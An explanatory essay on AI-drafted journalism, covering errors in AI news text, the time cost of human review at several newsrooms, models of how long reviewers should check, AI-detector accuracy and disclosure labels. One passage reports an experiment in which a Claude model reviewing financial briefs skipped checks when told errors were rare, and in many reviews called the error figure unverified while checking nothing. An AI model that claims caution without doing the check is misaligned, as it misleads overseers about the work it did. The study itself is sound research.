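The Washington Post introduced AI-generated podcasts, tailored to individual listeners, in late 2025. They contained errors, and staff objected after the launch. Some in the newsroom said that a human journalist would lose their job over such mistakes, according to Semafor's *‘Iterate through’*. Karen Pensiero, the head of standards, told staff that the errors had been "frustrating for all of us". Futurism's *Told You So* quotes an internal message in which an editor wrote that "if we were serious, we would pull this tool immediately".

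The Post kept the podcasts running. In a defence quoted in Briefly's *Washington Post Says It Will Continue AI-Generating Error Filled Podcasts*, it said that they were in beta, a public trial stage, and that companies develop digital products this way. The defence has some force, because users of a beta version expect faults and a trial with real listeners can reveal problems that internal testing would miss. But it fits software better than news, because a listener who hears an invented quotation has no sign that anything went wrong, whereas a user can see that an app has crashed.

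The format also made the usual kind of approval almost impossible, because every listener could get a different programme and no editor could listen to them all in advance. The only effective refusal would have been to withdraw the whole product. Editors at the Post could warn about the product, but they did not have the authority to withdraw it.

Reviewers can also lack power in a less visible way, even when they have full formal authority. An editor who may reject any AI draft but must then write the replacement herself by noon will hesitate to reject one. Beck and colleagues found that even having to type in the right number made people reject fewer suggestions.

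### The reply that reviewers miss human errors too

Defenders of AI drafting can point out that editors have always let mistakes through. Newspapers ran corrections columns long before language models existed, and nobody concluded that editing was worthless. If reviewers miss a similar share of errors whether a person or an AI wrote the text, then the failures described here come from reviewing, and AI has only drawn attention to them.

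No approval step catches every error, so the fair question is whether reviewed AI text contains more errors than reviewed human text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) provides the best available evidence. It reports a manual check of 200 published newspaper articles, 100 that detection software had classified as AI-generated and 100 that it had classified as human-written. The check found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and in 5 of the human-written ones. Typical examples were fabricated quotations, wrong statistics and misdated events.

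With samples of this size, the true figures could plausibly be from 32 to 51 percent for AI articles and from 2 to 11 percent for human ones, so chance can't explain the gap. Errors by the detection software are also unlikely to explain it, because the software flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, when almost nobody was using AI writing tools.

The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Newspapers that publish AI articles may also employ fewer editors, which would explain part of the gap. Nobody knows how many of the 100 AI articles a person had reviewed. The articles also date from 2025 or earlier, so today's models may well do better. However, the mistakes at the Times, Ars Technica and the Bee all happened in 2026.

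Doubts about AI text are also harder to resolve. An editor who doubts a quotation can ask the reporter, who will usually have notes, a recording or at least a memory of the conversation. A model that invented a quotation has no such record, and asking it may only produce another invention. AI errors also tend to follow patterns. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who corrected a machine's labels made more systematic mistakes than people who labeled from scratch, whose mistakes were more random. A second reader helps most against random mistakes, because two people are unlikely to make the same one.

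Reviewers can introduce mistakes when the AI is better at the task than they are. One of the emissions tables in Beck and colleagues' experiment came with a correct answer that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with the accounting rules, and only 21 percent of participants accepted it. An editor who rejected such a figure and changed it would have added an error to a correct text. In a statistical review of 106 experiments, discussed by Recchia and colleagues, people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, although the effect did not appear in the most recent studies. Adding a person usually lowered performance when the AI was the better of the two, but the combination beat both when the person was better.

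## What checking costs and who should do it

An AI draft saves time only if checking and fixing it takes less time than writing the text by hand. How long the check takes depends heavily on how well the reviewer knows the original work. A reporter who has just covered a bus fare rise can read a summary of her story and notice at once if the fare is wrong. A colleague would first have to read the story, and perhaps the council's papers, to know what the summary should contain.

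People remember what they produced far better than what they only read, according to an analysis of 86 studies cited by Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, in the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden — and a drag on productivity* (2026). Feigh adds that writers usually know when a text is done, but reviewers find it hard to know when to stop because they can't tell whether there is an error, where it might be or what form it might take. Someone who did the reporting has a better idea of where to look for errors.

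### Summaries at Bergens Tidende

Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, asked three Norwegian news organisations what their human checks cost. None had measured it, but one editor at Bergens Tidende, a regional daily, could compare the check with the work it replaces. Its reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day. For now the newspaper doesn't let AI write these stories, but AI writes a short version of each finished one. The reporter checks the short version, and then an editor looks at it.

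Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, estimates that a reporter who knows the story takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to check the short version, and that the editor spends another minute or two. A reporter would need three to five minutes to write it by hand. Vold guesses that about one in ten short versions needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the text misses what the reporter considers the main point. As far as the paper knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way.

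These are one editor's estimates, collected by Trattner, who directs a research centre at the University of Bergen that Bergens Tidende and its owner, Schibsted Media, help to fund. He was also preparing a grant application with Fjell-Ljom, a small local paper and the third organisation he asked. He declares both interests in the article.

Trattner concludes that checking a summary took less time than writing one. This is true for the reporter, who needs at most two minutes to check and at least three to write. With the editor included, checking takes roughly one to four minutes, compared with three to five for writing, so a slow check of an easy summary could take longer than writing it. But an editor would probably glance at a handwritten summary too, in which case using AI doesn't add her minute or two.

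The task is also unusually easy to check, because everything in the summary should come from a story the reporter has just finished. Vold told Trattner that hallucinations "almost never" appear in the summaries, while Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted, called hallucinations "surprisingly common" in AI-generated content generally. Trattner suggests that narrow tasks may produce fewer errors, or that reviewers who know the material may spot them faster, but he can't tell which explanation is right. Liz Lohn of the Financial Times reported that after several months of AI bullet points at the top of its articles, nobody had needed to change anything factual, according to the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2025* (2025).

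### Time saved and errors published

Two short formulas show how the costs fit together. The time saved on each text is

time saved = w − (c + q·f)

Here w is the time it takes to write the text by hand, c is the time spent checking the AI's draft, q is the share of drafts that are faulty and f is the time it takes to fix a faulty one. The share of texts that readers see with a fault is

published error rate = q(1 − d)

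where d is the share of faults that the check catches.

The table applies both formulas to a summary of a news story. The writing time and the reporter's and editor's checking times are the midpoints of Vold's ranges, and the fault rate is his guess. The other inputs are assumptions. A colleague who hasn't already read the story could easily need five minutes to read 800 words and check the summary against them.

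| | Reporter who wrote the story | Reporter, then editor | Colleague new to the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand, w | 4 min | 4 min | 4 min |
| Checking, c | 1 min | 2.5 min | 5 min (assumed) |
| Faulty drafts, q | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Fixing, f | 2 min (assumed) | 2 min (assumed) | 4 min (assumed) |
| Faults caught, d | 90% (assumed) | 95% (assumed) | 60% (assumed) |
| Time saved per summary | 2.8 min | 1.3 min | −1.4 min |
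| Published error rate | 1% | 0.5% | 4% |

On these figures, having a colleague do the check instead of the reporter turns a time saving into a loss and lets through four times as many faults. Even in the good cases, the savings are modest. With both checks, a paper that produces 15 to 20 summaries a day saves 20 to 26 minutes a day across the newsroom.

The editor spends a minute and a half checking each summary and prevents one more fault in every 200, so preventing each extra fault takes 300 minutes of editing. That would be too long to spend on clumsy grammar, but worthwhile for a wrong name in a story about a crime. A newspaper could reasonably have an editor check summaries of court reports and leave the sports results to the reporter.

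Vold's figure of one in ten also needs care, because it includes only the faults that reviewers noticed. If reviewers catch 80 percent of faults and fix one summary in ten, 12.5 percent of drafts are faulty and 2.5 percent are published with a fault. A newsroom whose reviewers stopped looking would record hardly any faults and conclude that the tool rarely made them.

The assumed catch rates may also be too high. Illingworth (2026), in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, describes a study from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people checked an AI's answers. Those working alone caught 36.7 percent of its errors, and those with an AI assistant caught 20.6 percent. If one draft in ten were faulty, 6.3 percent of texts would go out with a fault at the first rate and 7.9 percent at the second. The participants were checking answers they had not helped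 produce, so reporters checking summaries of their own stories should do better.

The result also suggests that a checker model belongs before human review. At the Norwegian tabloid VG, a second model rejects poor suggestions before a journalist sees them, which lowers q and takes little staff time. An AI that advises the reviewer during the check may also lower d, through automation bias.

### How long a reviewer should look

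A reviewer can always save time by checking less, which looks like a gain if only time is measured. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) sets out to measure what is lost as well. The title refers to Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who tried shaving with two razors at once and saved 44 seconds, but spent two minutes bandaging his throat.

Lijo models the check as a search. If a draft contains a fault, the reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find it. Fixing it takes f minutes, and publishing it costs somebody h minutes later on, in corrections, complaints and repairs. Checking is worthwhile only if the share of faulty drafts, q, is above a threshold:

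q₀ = κ / (h − f)

When the share of faulty drafts, q, is above the threshold, q₀, the best length for the check is κ × ln(q/q₀) minutes, where κ is the number of minutes it takes to find a fault and ln is the natural logarithm. Lijo's example assumes that a fault takes five minutes to find and ten to fix, and that it does damage equivalent to 600 minutes if readers see it. This puts the threshold at about 0.85 percent. The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes checking each draft if 10 percent are faulty, but less than one minute if only 1 percent are.

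In both cases, 0.85 percent of texts are published with a fault. A sensible reviewer stops when another minute of checking would probably save less than a minute of work later. She reaches that point at the same remaining risk however good the AI is. So until the AI is reliable enough to need no check, a better model speeds up the work but leaves readers with as many errors as before.

Making the check easier reduces errors, so it helps if the checker is close to the story. Suppose that a reporter takes one minute on average to find a fault in a summary of her own story, and a stranger takes five, as in Lijo's example. If 10 percent of drafts are faulty and the other numbers are unchanged, the reporter should check for four minutes and will miss faults in 0.17 percent of drafts. The stranger should check for 12 minutes and will miss five times as many. The one-minute figure is invented, but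 in the model a checker who finds faults faster lets fewer through.

In the model, if a reviewer counts only the hour she would lose to a mistake and ignores the 600 minutes everyone would lose, the threshold for checking rises to 10 percent. If the tool is wrong one time in ten, her own best choice is then not to check at all.

Overestimating the AI wastes time in the same way. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who thinks the tool makes a tenth of its actual errors saves about 12 minutes per draft but causes a total loss of 33.5 minutes once the extra mistakes are counted. Underestimating the tool by the same factor loses only about seven minutes, so a reviewer who is unsure should lean towards distrusting it. Before dropping the check altogether, a publisher would need about 352 consecutive drafts that people had checked and found free of errors to be 95 percent confident that the error rate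 was below the threshold.

The model assumes that each draft has at most one important fault and that the chance of finding it is steady. Some of its exact results fail under other assumptions, but the conclusion that overtrust never slows the work or makes it more accurate holds for any pattern of search.

Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers, so the results give no direct evidence about people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to check short briefs, each containing nine figures from three companies' financial filings. It could look up one line of a filing at a time, and its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Lijo decided which briefs contained a wrong figure and what to tell Claude about the error rate.

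When 30 percent of the briefs were wrong and the model had that information, no wrong figure got through. When the instructions gave the error rate as 3 percent, the model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5 percent of briefs. Every review that looked up a line exposing the error corrected it, so wrong figures got through only when the model hadn't looked up such a line. Lijo also added a warning to treat claims about the tool's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews with this warning, the model described the 3 percent figure as unverified but checked nothing.

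The experiment was small and used one reviewer model, planted errors and explicit prices. Lijo works on Rōmy, a product that builds AI software, and prepared the paper with substantial help from Claude. If human reviewers respond similarly, the reliability figure a newsroom gives its staff will largely determine how much they check. A figure measured on sports results could then cause serious harm if the same editors relied on it when reviewing a court report.

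### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Feigh argues that checking often offsets AI's productivity gains, but she says the studies do not establish a universal "tax" on AI work. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, goes further, presenting her article as showing that errors are erasing any gains.

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey uses the phrase "verification tax". In *AI productivity growth will not match the computer revolution*, he defines net productivity as the time saved on a draft minus the time spent making it trustworthy, which is essentially the time formula above. He thinks the balance depends on the task. An AI assistant raised productivity in customer support by about 14 percent, partly because the work was standardised and the answers were easy to judge. Where mistakes are serious and correctness is hard to judge, checking can take more time than the draft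 saves.

The surveys people cite as evidence that AI's time savings are largely lost to rework show a smaller problem than their headlines suggest. Workday (2026) surveyed 3,200 employees who use AI at companies with revenue of at least $100 million. It found that they lose nearly 40 percent of the time AI saves to correcting, rewriting and checking, and that only 14 percent consistently get clearly positive results. Even at that rate, someone who saves five hours a week keeps about three. Workday also has a reason to stress the problem, because it sells AI software and blames the rework on generic tools.

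Another survey, by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab, asked 1,150 American desk workers about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but isn't useful. BetterUp reports that each case took about two hours to resolve. Jacobs, in *Stop the workslop*, quotes a BetterUp researcher as saying that this is only about 20 minutes more than if the sender had not used AI. Workers would therefore have spent most of the two hours dealing with the colleague's work anyway.

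Experiments have found both that AI slows work down and that it speeds it up. In the best-known study to find a slowdown, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced software developers complete 246 tasks in early 2025, some with AI and some without. They took 19 percent longer with AI. Lijo reanalysed the data and found that they can also support a slowdown of 24 percent, and that AI may have helped on anywhere from 3 to 82 percent of the tasks. In METR's follow-up late that year, returning developers were 18 percent faster with AI, but the group included only nine developers and METR warned that they might not be representative.

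The developers in METR's study also believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, misjudging its effect by about 40 percentage points. This is a reason to distrust anyone's impression of time saved, including the answers to both surveys and Vold's estimates.

Two experiments that Lijo summarises are closer to publishing. In one, people did writing tasks in 40 percent less time with AI and received higher grades. In the other, management consultants worked on a problem that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those given GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26 minutes instead of 38, but only 60 percent reached the right answer, compared with 84.5 percent of those without AI. Dividing the minutes saved by the increase in the error rate shows that the AI saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to put right. A newspaper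 that has to correct a false quotation, apologise for it and answer complaints would easily spend longer than that.

Checking also limits how much time any model can save. In OpenAI's GDPval test, experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a professional task and 109 to review an AI's version. If every output gets that review, an expert can work at most 3.7 times as fast, even if the model is perfect and answers instantly. In its announcement, OpenAI described the models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, a figure that excludes review time.

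The evidence suggests that checking can cancel the saving when a reviewer has to learn the subject before judging the draft (in the time formula, c approaches w). It doesn't show that checking cancels the saving in general. A reporter checking a short summary of their own story already knows the subject, so the Bergen figures may not apply to a full draft on an unfamiliar subject.

### A rewrite desk in Cleveland

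Some publishers have separated reporting from writing. CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) describes an "AI rewrite desk" at Cleveland.com. Reporters send their notes to a specialist, Joshua Newman, who uses an in-house version of ChatGPT to turn them into articles. Newman and the reporter then both check each article.

Newman and the reporter can catch different errors. Newman sees many AI drafts and can learn how they tend to go wrong. But he joined in January 2026 from a site in Austin, Texas, so he is unlikely to know a rural Ohio county as well as a reporter who has visited residents in their homes. The reporter also heard the original quotations, which the newsroom has found the AI is most likely to get wrong. When an article starts from a press release or meeting transcript that a reporter only forwarded, nobody at the paper has firsthand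 knowledge of the material, so checking it properly should take longer.

Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, says that reporters produce as many stories as before, that they have gained an extra day for reporting in the field, and that no AI errors have been published. The extra day does not account for the time Newman spends. If he works five days a week and each reporter gains one, the newsroom gains hours overall only if the desk serves more than five reporters. The arrangement may still be worthwhile with fewer, since reporters can find stories through interviews that they would miss if they spent the day typing.

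Chris Quinn, the editor of Cleveland.com, has suggested giving the rewrite job to reporters straight out of college so that they learn what makes a good story. They might learn this, but they would also be checking drafts on subjects they had never covered, much as the intern who made TV2's election quiz did, and the arrangement would depend almost entirely on their checks.

### Fifty stories a day

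Time saved on each story can also go into producing more stories. Cleveland.com's newsroom had earlier tried AI tools that found material and helped with first drafts. The tools turned up more stories than expected, and reporters spent more time typing than ever. In a survey of British journalists, 59 percent of those who use AI every day said they spend too much time on low-level tasks, compared with 37 percent of those who never use it, according to Press Gazette. One possible reason, according to *With reservations*, a summary from LMU Munich, is that AI brings its own chores, such as writing prompts and checking output. Journalists with many low-level tasks may also be quicker to adopt AI, so the survey can't show whether using AI adds to those tasks.

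Nick Lichtenberg, an editor at the business magazine Fortune, often gives press releases or analysts' notes to AI tools and edits the articles they produce. WNYC's *The Future of AI in Journalism* reports that he produced more than 600 stories in about six months. He produced seven on one Wednesday in February, according to The Currency's *An AI upheaval is coming for media*. Over an eight-hour day, that would leave nearly 70 minutes for each, enough to check a short article against a press release and perhaps make a phone call.

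The business site Quartz leaves far less time. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under one person's byline on 8 October 2026, on subjects from dog breeds for children to drug research and cybersecurity. In an eight-hour day, that is just over nine minutes each. Waugh estimates the output at about 20,000 words a day, which would take 83 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. That leaves about seven and a half minutes per article to find the story, prompt the AI and check its draft.

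Colleagues not named in the byline may help check Quartz's articles. But most of the articles are rewrites of other sources' material, so the reporters who could check them in a minute usually work elsewhere. Whoever reviews them at Quartz has to check more than 50 subjects a day, usually without having done the original reporting.

Sannuta Raghu, who heads the AI lab at the Indian news site Scroll, told the Reuters Institute's conference that Scroll's policy of human review restricts its AI-assisted output to what her colleagues can monitor and verify. Scroll accepts this limit, which Quartz appears to resist. If checking a rewritten article properly takes 20 minutes, one person doing nothing else could check 24 in an eight-hour day.

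## What readers are told

Readers can't see how long a reviewer spent on an article, or whether anyone checked it, so they depend on what the publisher tells them. A publisher can disclose that AI wrote or altered the text, that a person reviewed it, and how the publication chose the topic and sources. Most publishers that disclose anything use a disclosure label, a notice that AI generated or altered the content.

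Suppose a newspaper runs an AI-drafted report on a rise in bus fares. A label would warn readers that the quotation from the passengers' group might be invented. A note that a reporter had called the group to confirm the quotation would remove that worry. Readers would still not know that an AI system had chosen the story over 200 others and drafted it only from the council's press release.

The Cleveland Plain Dealer tells readers in a note on AI-drafted articles that AI helped and that staff reviewed the result, according to SEJ's *An Ohio Newspaper Has A New Star Writer. It Isn't Human*. Readers don't learn what the review involved or why the newsroom chose the story. The Reuters Institute's *Rebuilding trust* recommends showing readers how journalists checked the facts, what sources they used and how they made editorial decisions.

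### An audit of American newspapers

The audit that found hallucinated claims in 41 of 100 AI-generated articles also measured how much AI text newspapers publish and how often they disclose it. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* first appeared in October 2025 and covers about 250,000 pieces. Of these, 186,507 are news articles that 1,528 newspapers put online between mid-June and mid-September 2025, 44,803 are opinion pieces from three national papers, and the rest are work by individual reporters.

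Pangram, a commercial AI detector, checked every article. It classified 5.2 percent of the news articles as AI-generated and 3.9 percent as a mixture of human and AI writing. The widely quoted figure of 9 percent is the sum of the two and applies only to the news articles.

The AI detector Pangram flagged 1.7 percent of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 percent at smaller ones. It flagged 27.7 percent of weather articles but only 5.2 percent of those on crime and justice. It also flagged 31 percent of articles in languages other than English.

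The researchers then looked for disclosures of AI use in 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found seven. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, and two had policies that banned it. The 2026 version of *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* reports that five of 100 flagged articles disclosed AI use.

The audit's sample included one article from each newspaper, so a village weekly counted as much as a large site that routinely labels AI text. The share of all AI articles with a label could therefore be higher than in the sample. Advance Publications, which owns Cleveland.com, discloses AI use in its weather reports, and Pangram flagged 81 percent of its weather coverage for AI use. Still, most newspapers in the sample did not tell readers about AI use. Mohit Iyyer, the audit's senior author, said in the University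 of Maryland's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed* that readers generally "don't have a way to know" whether a person or an AI wrote an article.

Some publishers can't tell readers about AI text because they don't know they have published it. In the Calexico Chronicle, the researchers found an article that Pangram classified as human-written but that contained an apparently AI-generated quotation, which the reporter had probably received in that form.

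### How the detector works and errs

Detectors look for patterns of wording associated with language models, as Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. The detector Pangram classifies a text segment by segment and calls it mixed when it finds both human and AI writing. It has no record of how the text was written, so a reporter who asks AI to tidy three paragraphs and one who asks it to write them from scratch could get the same result.

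The AI detector Pangram rarely mistakes human writing for AI. The version used in the audit wrongly flagged about 0.1 percent of opinion pieces published before AI writing tools were common. At that rate, mistakes would account for at most about 190 of the 17,059 news articles it flagged. Mistakes make up a larger share of flagged articles where AI text is rare. At the three national papers, Pangram flagged about 72 of 10,129 articles in the summer of 2025, and about ten of those, or one in seven, could be mistakes. Pangram is therefore better at estimating totals than at proving that a particular journalist used AI, and the audit's researchers caution against using it as such proof.

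Missed AI text affects the total too. If p is the true share of AI articles, s the share of them that the detector catches, and e the share of human articles that it wrongly flags, then

flagged share = p × s + (1 − p) × e

which gives

p = (flagged share − e) / (s − e)

If a detector flags 9.1 percent of all articles, catches 96.5 percent of AI articles and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of human-written ones, the true share of AI articles is 9.3 percent. If it catches only 80 percent of AI articles, the true share is 11.3 percent. Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate correction, in which error rates vary with language, text length and type of website.

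The 96.5 percent figure comes from *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), which tested a newer version of Pangram on texts written entirely by AI. That version also flagged none of 9,687 English texts written by people. Both the paper's team and the audit's team include Pangram Labs employees, although the audit cites a separate study that found a false-positive rate of 0.08 percent.

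Lightly edited text is harder to classify because people disagree about what counts as AI writing. Desai and colleagues counted any human text that had passed through a language model as AI prose, even in a set where the model had changed a median of 2 percent of the words. Pangram reports AI assistance only above a certain amount of editing. The surrounding text can also change how it classifies a passage. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes submitting a published article that openly included passages by ChatGPT. Pangram rated the document 93 percent human and placed some of the ChatGPT passages in segments it classified as human with high confidence. One unusual document is weak evidence of the overall error rate, but newspaper articles also often combine quotations, background and new writing.

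### Newer counts

Later counts cover different material, so none shows directly how the 9 percent has changed. *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Semafor used Pangram to check 310 guest articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal in the month to late August 2026. Pangram classified ten as at least 80 percent AI-written and another 40 as partly AI-written, or 16 percent in all.

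In the summer of 2025, the audit had flagged 4.6 percent of opinion pieces in the same papers. That figure included staff columnists, who almost never used AI, so leaving them out explains some of the difference.

Pangram also labelled 188 of 1,000 American news articles from 10 and 11 November 2026 as containing AI writing. Desai and colleagues assembled that set to test detectors on recent text, so the result can't be used to estimate how common AI articles are. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24 percent of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 11.6 percent on the sites most prominent in the web's network of links.

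Readers who suspect that AI wrote a column can now paste it into a chatbot and get a fairly reliable answer. Desai and colleagues gave general-purpose models one text at a time, with a simple prompt and no web access. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 percent of the fully AI-generated texts, the same share as Pangram, and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human ones. Checking a thousand documents cost $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol at standard prices, compared with $376 for Pangram. But a detector can't show whether anyone called the passengers' group, so readers still need the publisher to tell them about the review.

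### Two papers on one-line and detailed labels

Publishers worry that AI labels will put readers off. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, tested whether the amount of detail in the labels matters. They had ChatGPT-4o produce a lightly edited version and a largely rewritten version of each of six real news stories, three on politics and three on lifestyle. They analysed results for 34 of the 40 people they recruited around a research campus.

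Everyone first read four articles without labels. One group then read eight articles with one-line labels, and the other read eight with detailed ones. For the largely rewritten articles, the one-line label was "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The detailed label listed the AI's tasks, added that human editors had reviewed the final version, and gave an address for reporting errors.

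After each article, participants rated its fairness, accuracy and lack of bias, and could spend a token to see the original source. After each set of four articles, they decided whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet that published them.

| | No label | One-line label | Detailed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (3 to 15) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
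| Readers who would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Readers checked sources more after seeing either kind of label, but only the detailed label reduced trust. That drop came from the lifestyle articles, where average trust fell from 9.9 without a label to 9.2 with a detailed one. Trust in the political articles hardly changed. The lower subscription rate with detailed labels was not quite statistically significant overall, but it was significant for the largely rewritten articles, at 22 percent.

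These effects are uncertain. The percentages imply that the group with detailed labels had 18 people, so the 22 percent who would subscribe were four readers. Everyone read the unlabelled articles first, so some of the change could have come from tiredness or familiarity with the task. Comparing the two groups that saw labels avoids that problem, but their labels differed in length, in what they disclosed about the AI and in whether they mentioned human review, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. It does suggest that a promise of human review is not enough to offset whatever readers dislike about a detailed label.

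The researchers had meant source-checking as a measure of distrust, but in interviews 22 participants said they had checked a source out of interest in the topic, and 19 mentioned trust. A label that leads readers to look up an article's source benefits them, even if the publisher sees the checking as a lack of confidence.

A label can only affect readers who notice it. Six of the 40 participants missed or did not read the label in at least one session, despite instructions to read it, and the researchers excluded them. The share would probably be much higher among people reading on a phone without instructions.

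Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, measured eye movements, apparently in the same session with the same 34 people, so their study is not an independent test. One-line labels made readers' eyes rest longer on each spot (longer fixations) and make more jumps between spots (saccades), both of which indicate closer visual attention. Detailed labels did not increase either measure, and neither label changed pupil size or how demanding participants found the reading.

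The researchers think a short label tells readers that AI was involved without explaining how, so readers search the article for clues. The wording may matter more than the length. The effect was strongest for the lightly edited articles, whose one-line label said that an AI tool had added "an extra layer to the editing process". One participant doubted that her mother would understand this. Readers may also have skimmed the detailed labels, since six people said readers were likely to skip such labels and some compared them to cookie notices. The eye-tracking figures cover the label and the article together, so they can't show which explanation is right.

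Of the 34 participants, 22 preferred the detailed label and 11 the short one. Fifteen suggested a short label that readers could open for more information. Prajod and colleagues conclude that news organisations could favour concise labels, since these kept trust at the same level as no label. A publisher that mainly wants to inform readers might choose differently, because most participants wanted the extra information.

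Listing an article's sources may do more for readers' trust than disclosing the use of AI. Prajod and colleagues describe an earlier study in which readers trusted articles less when a label identified them as AI-generated, but the loss was smaller when the articles listed their sources. None of the labels in their own experiment listed sources or explained how the outlet had chosen its topics. The researchers based the wording on existing practice at outlets including the Mirror in Britain and the Danish broadcaster DR.

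### Whether reviewed text needs a label

The argument that it doesn't goes roughly as follows.

1. Readers rely on a publication to get things right and to answer for its mistakes.
2. An editor who has properly checked a text and stands behind it provides both, whoever or whatever wrote the draft.
3. So a label on reviewed text gives readers nothing they need.

The EU's exception for reviewed text rests on similar reasoning. Newspapers also don't tell readers when a sub-editor has rewritten half a story, and few readers would want them to. Defenders of the exception can add that a label may mislead readers. Altay and Gilardi, whose work Prajod and colleagues cite, found that people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or AI had written them. They attributed this to readers assuming that AI had produced the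 whole story without human supervision. If an editor has checked every line, the label leaves readers who make that assumption less well informed than no label would.

The second premise depends on the editor having properly checked the text. Reviewers miss many errors, and readers can't tell a careful check from a quick approval. Until they can, knowing that AI wrote a text helps them judge how likely it is to contain a mistake. This reply would no longer be convincing if publishers showed that their reviews worked, for example by reporting how many planted errors their reviewers catch.

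The first premise is harder to defend, because readers may want to know about AI for reasons other than accuracy.

| Why a reader wants to know | What she needs to be told | Is a sound review enough? |
|---|---|---|
| To judge whether the text is accurate | What someone checked | Yes |
| To know whose thoughts and words she is reading | Who supplied the argument and who wrote it | No |
| To decide whether the outlet is worth paying for | How much of the work people did | No |
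| To judge whether the coverage is slanted | How the outlet chose topics and sources | No, and nor is an AI label |

One participant in the label experiment gave the third reason, seeing no need to subscribe to an outlet that makes most of its material with AI because "I can just get the news myself." This objection may underrate the editing, but it is reasonable to consider before paying, and it applies even if the articles are accurate.

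People can argue that publishers should disclose AI use even if some readers have no reason to care about it, because the publisher knows how it made the text, the reader doesn't, and the reader should decide whether AI use matters. Surveys cited in the newspaper audit suggest that many people think it does. About three quarters of Americans consider it important to know whether AI wrote the text they are reading, and 56 percent would have less confidence in a news article if they knew AI had written it.

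However, a duty to tell readers everything they might care about would have no limit. Few people want a notice that a reporter used a spellchecker. The audit's researchers suggest that newspapers publish a list of which AI uses need no disclosure, such as grammar checks, which do, such as summaries and substantial rewrites, and which they forbid. This seems a sensible compromise, since readers who care about small changes can look up the policy and others don't have to read labels about them.

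### When honesty costs trust

Researchers call the conflict between openness and trust the "transparency dilemma". Suppose a label costs a publisher L subscribers, readers discovering undisclosed AI use would cost it D, and the chance of discovery is r. A publisher that cares only about subscriptions will hide its use of AI when

r × D < L

Labeling AI use might lose a publisher 5 percent of its subscribers, while a scandal over hiding it might lose 20 percent. In that case, hiding it would lose fewer subscribers on average as long as the chance of discovery was below one in four. These numbers are invented, but detectors that any reader can use make discovery more likely, which strengthens the case for honesty.

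There is also some reason to think L is shrinking. Fast Company (2025) argues that most scandals over AI articles arose because the publication had presented the articles as human-written, as with Sports Illustrated's fake writers. When a publisher is open about using AI, as ESPN is with write-ups of certain sports games, it is "increasingly a non-event". But sports results are an easy case, and readers might respond very differently to an investigation openly written by AI.

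If a newspaper's AI articles contain more errors than its human-written ones, readers are right to trust them less, and a label that lowers their trust is useful. The loss of trust is unfair to a publisher whose reviewers check thoroughly. It is also unfair when competitors don't disclose their use of AI, because readers then penalise the outlet that did and assume that people wrote everything else.

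### A billionaire's column

The dispute became public in August 2026, when the Wall Street Journal published a column by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticising Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's interventions in the bond market. Readers noticed phrases typical of AI writing, and Pangram rated the column 100 percent AI. Druckenmiller readily confirmed that he had used AI. He told the news site NOTUS that he writes everything with it, for the same reason he uses a calculator for maths. "My name is on the piece," he said. "It's my message" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing*).

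Paul Gigot, who runs the Journal's opinion pages, defended Druckenmiller. Gigot judges a piece by whether it "reflects an author's original argument" and whether the author has the standing to make it. Nover (2026) reports in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* that the Journal added no note about AI, even after Druckenmiller confirmed using it. The Journal's newsroom follows different standards, under which a journalist reviews any work that includes AI material. LoGiurato (2026) reports in *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* that some newsroom staff and the paper's union raised concerns about the precedent.

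Gigot's test is based on the assumption that readers of an opinion piece want to know what the author thinks and don't much care who chose the words. Joe Weisenthal, a Bloomberg podcast host, drew a comparison with ghostwriting, noting that prominent people have long signed columns written entirely by subordinates. Readers could still learn from a ghostwritten column what Druckenmiller thought of Bessent's policy, which was the reason for publishing his piece.

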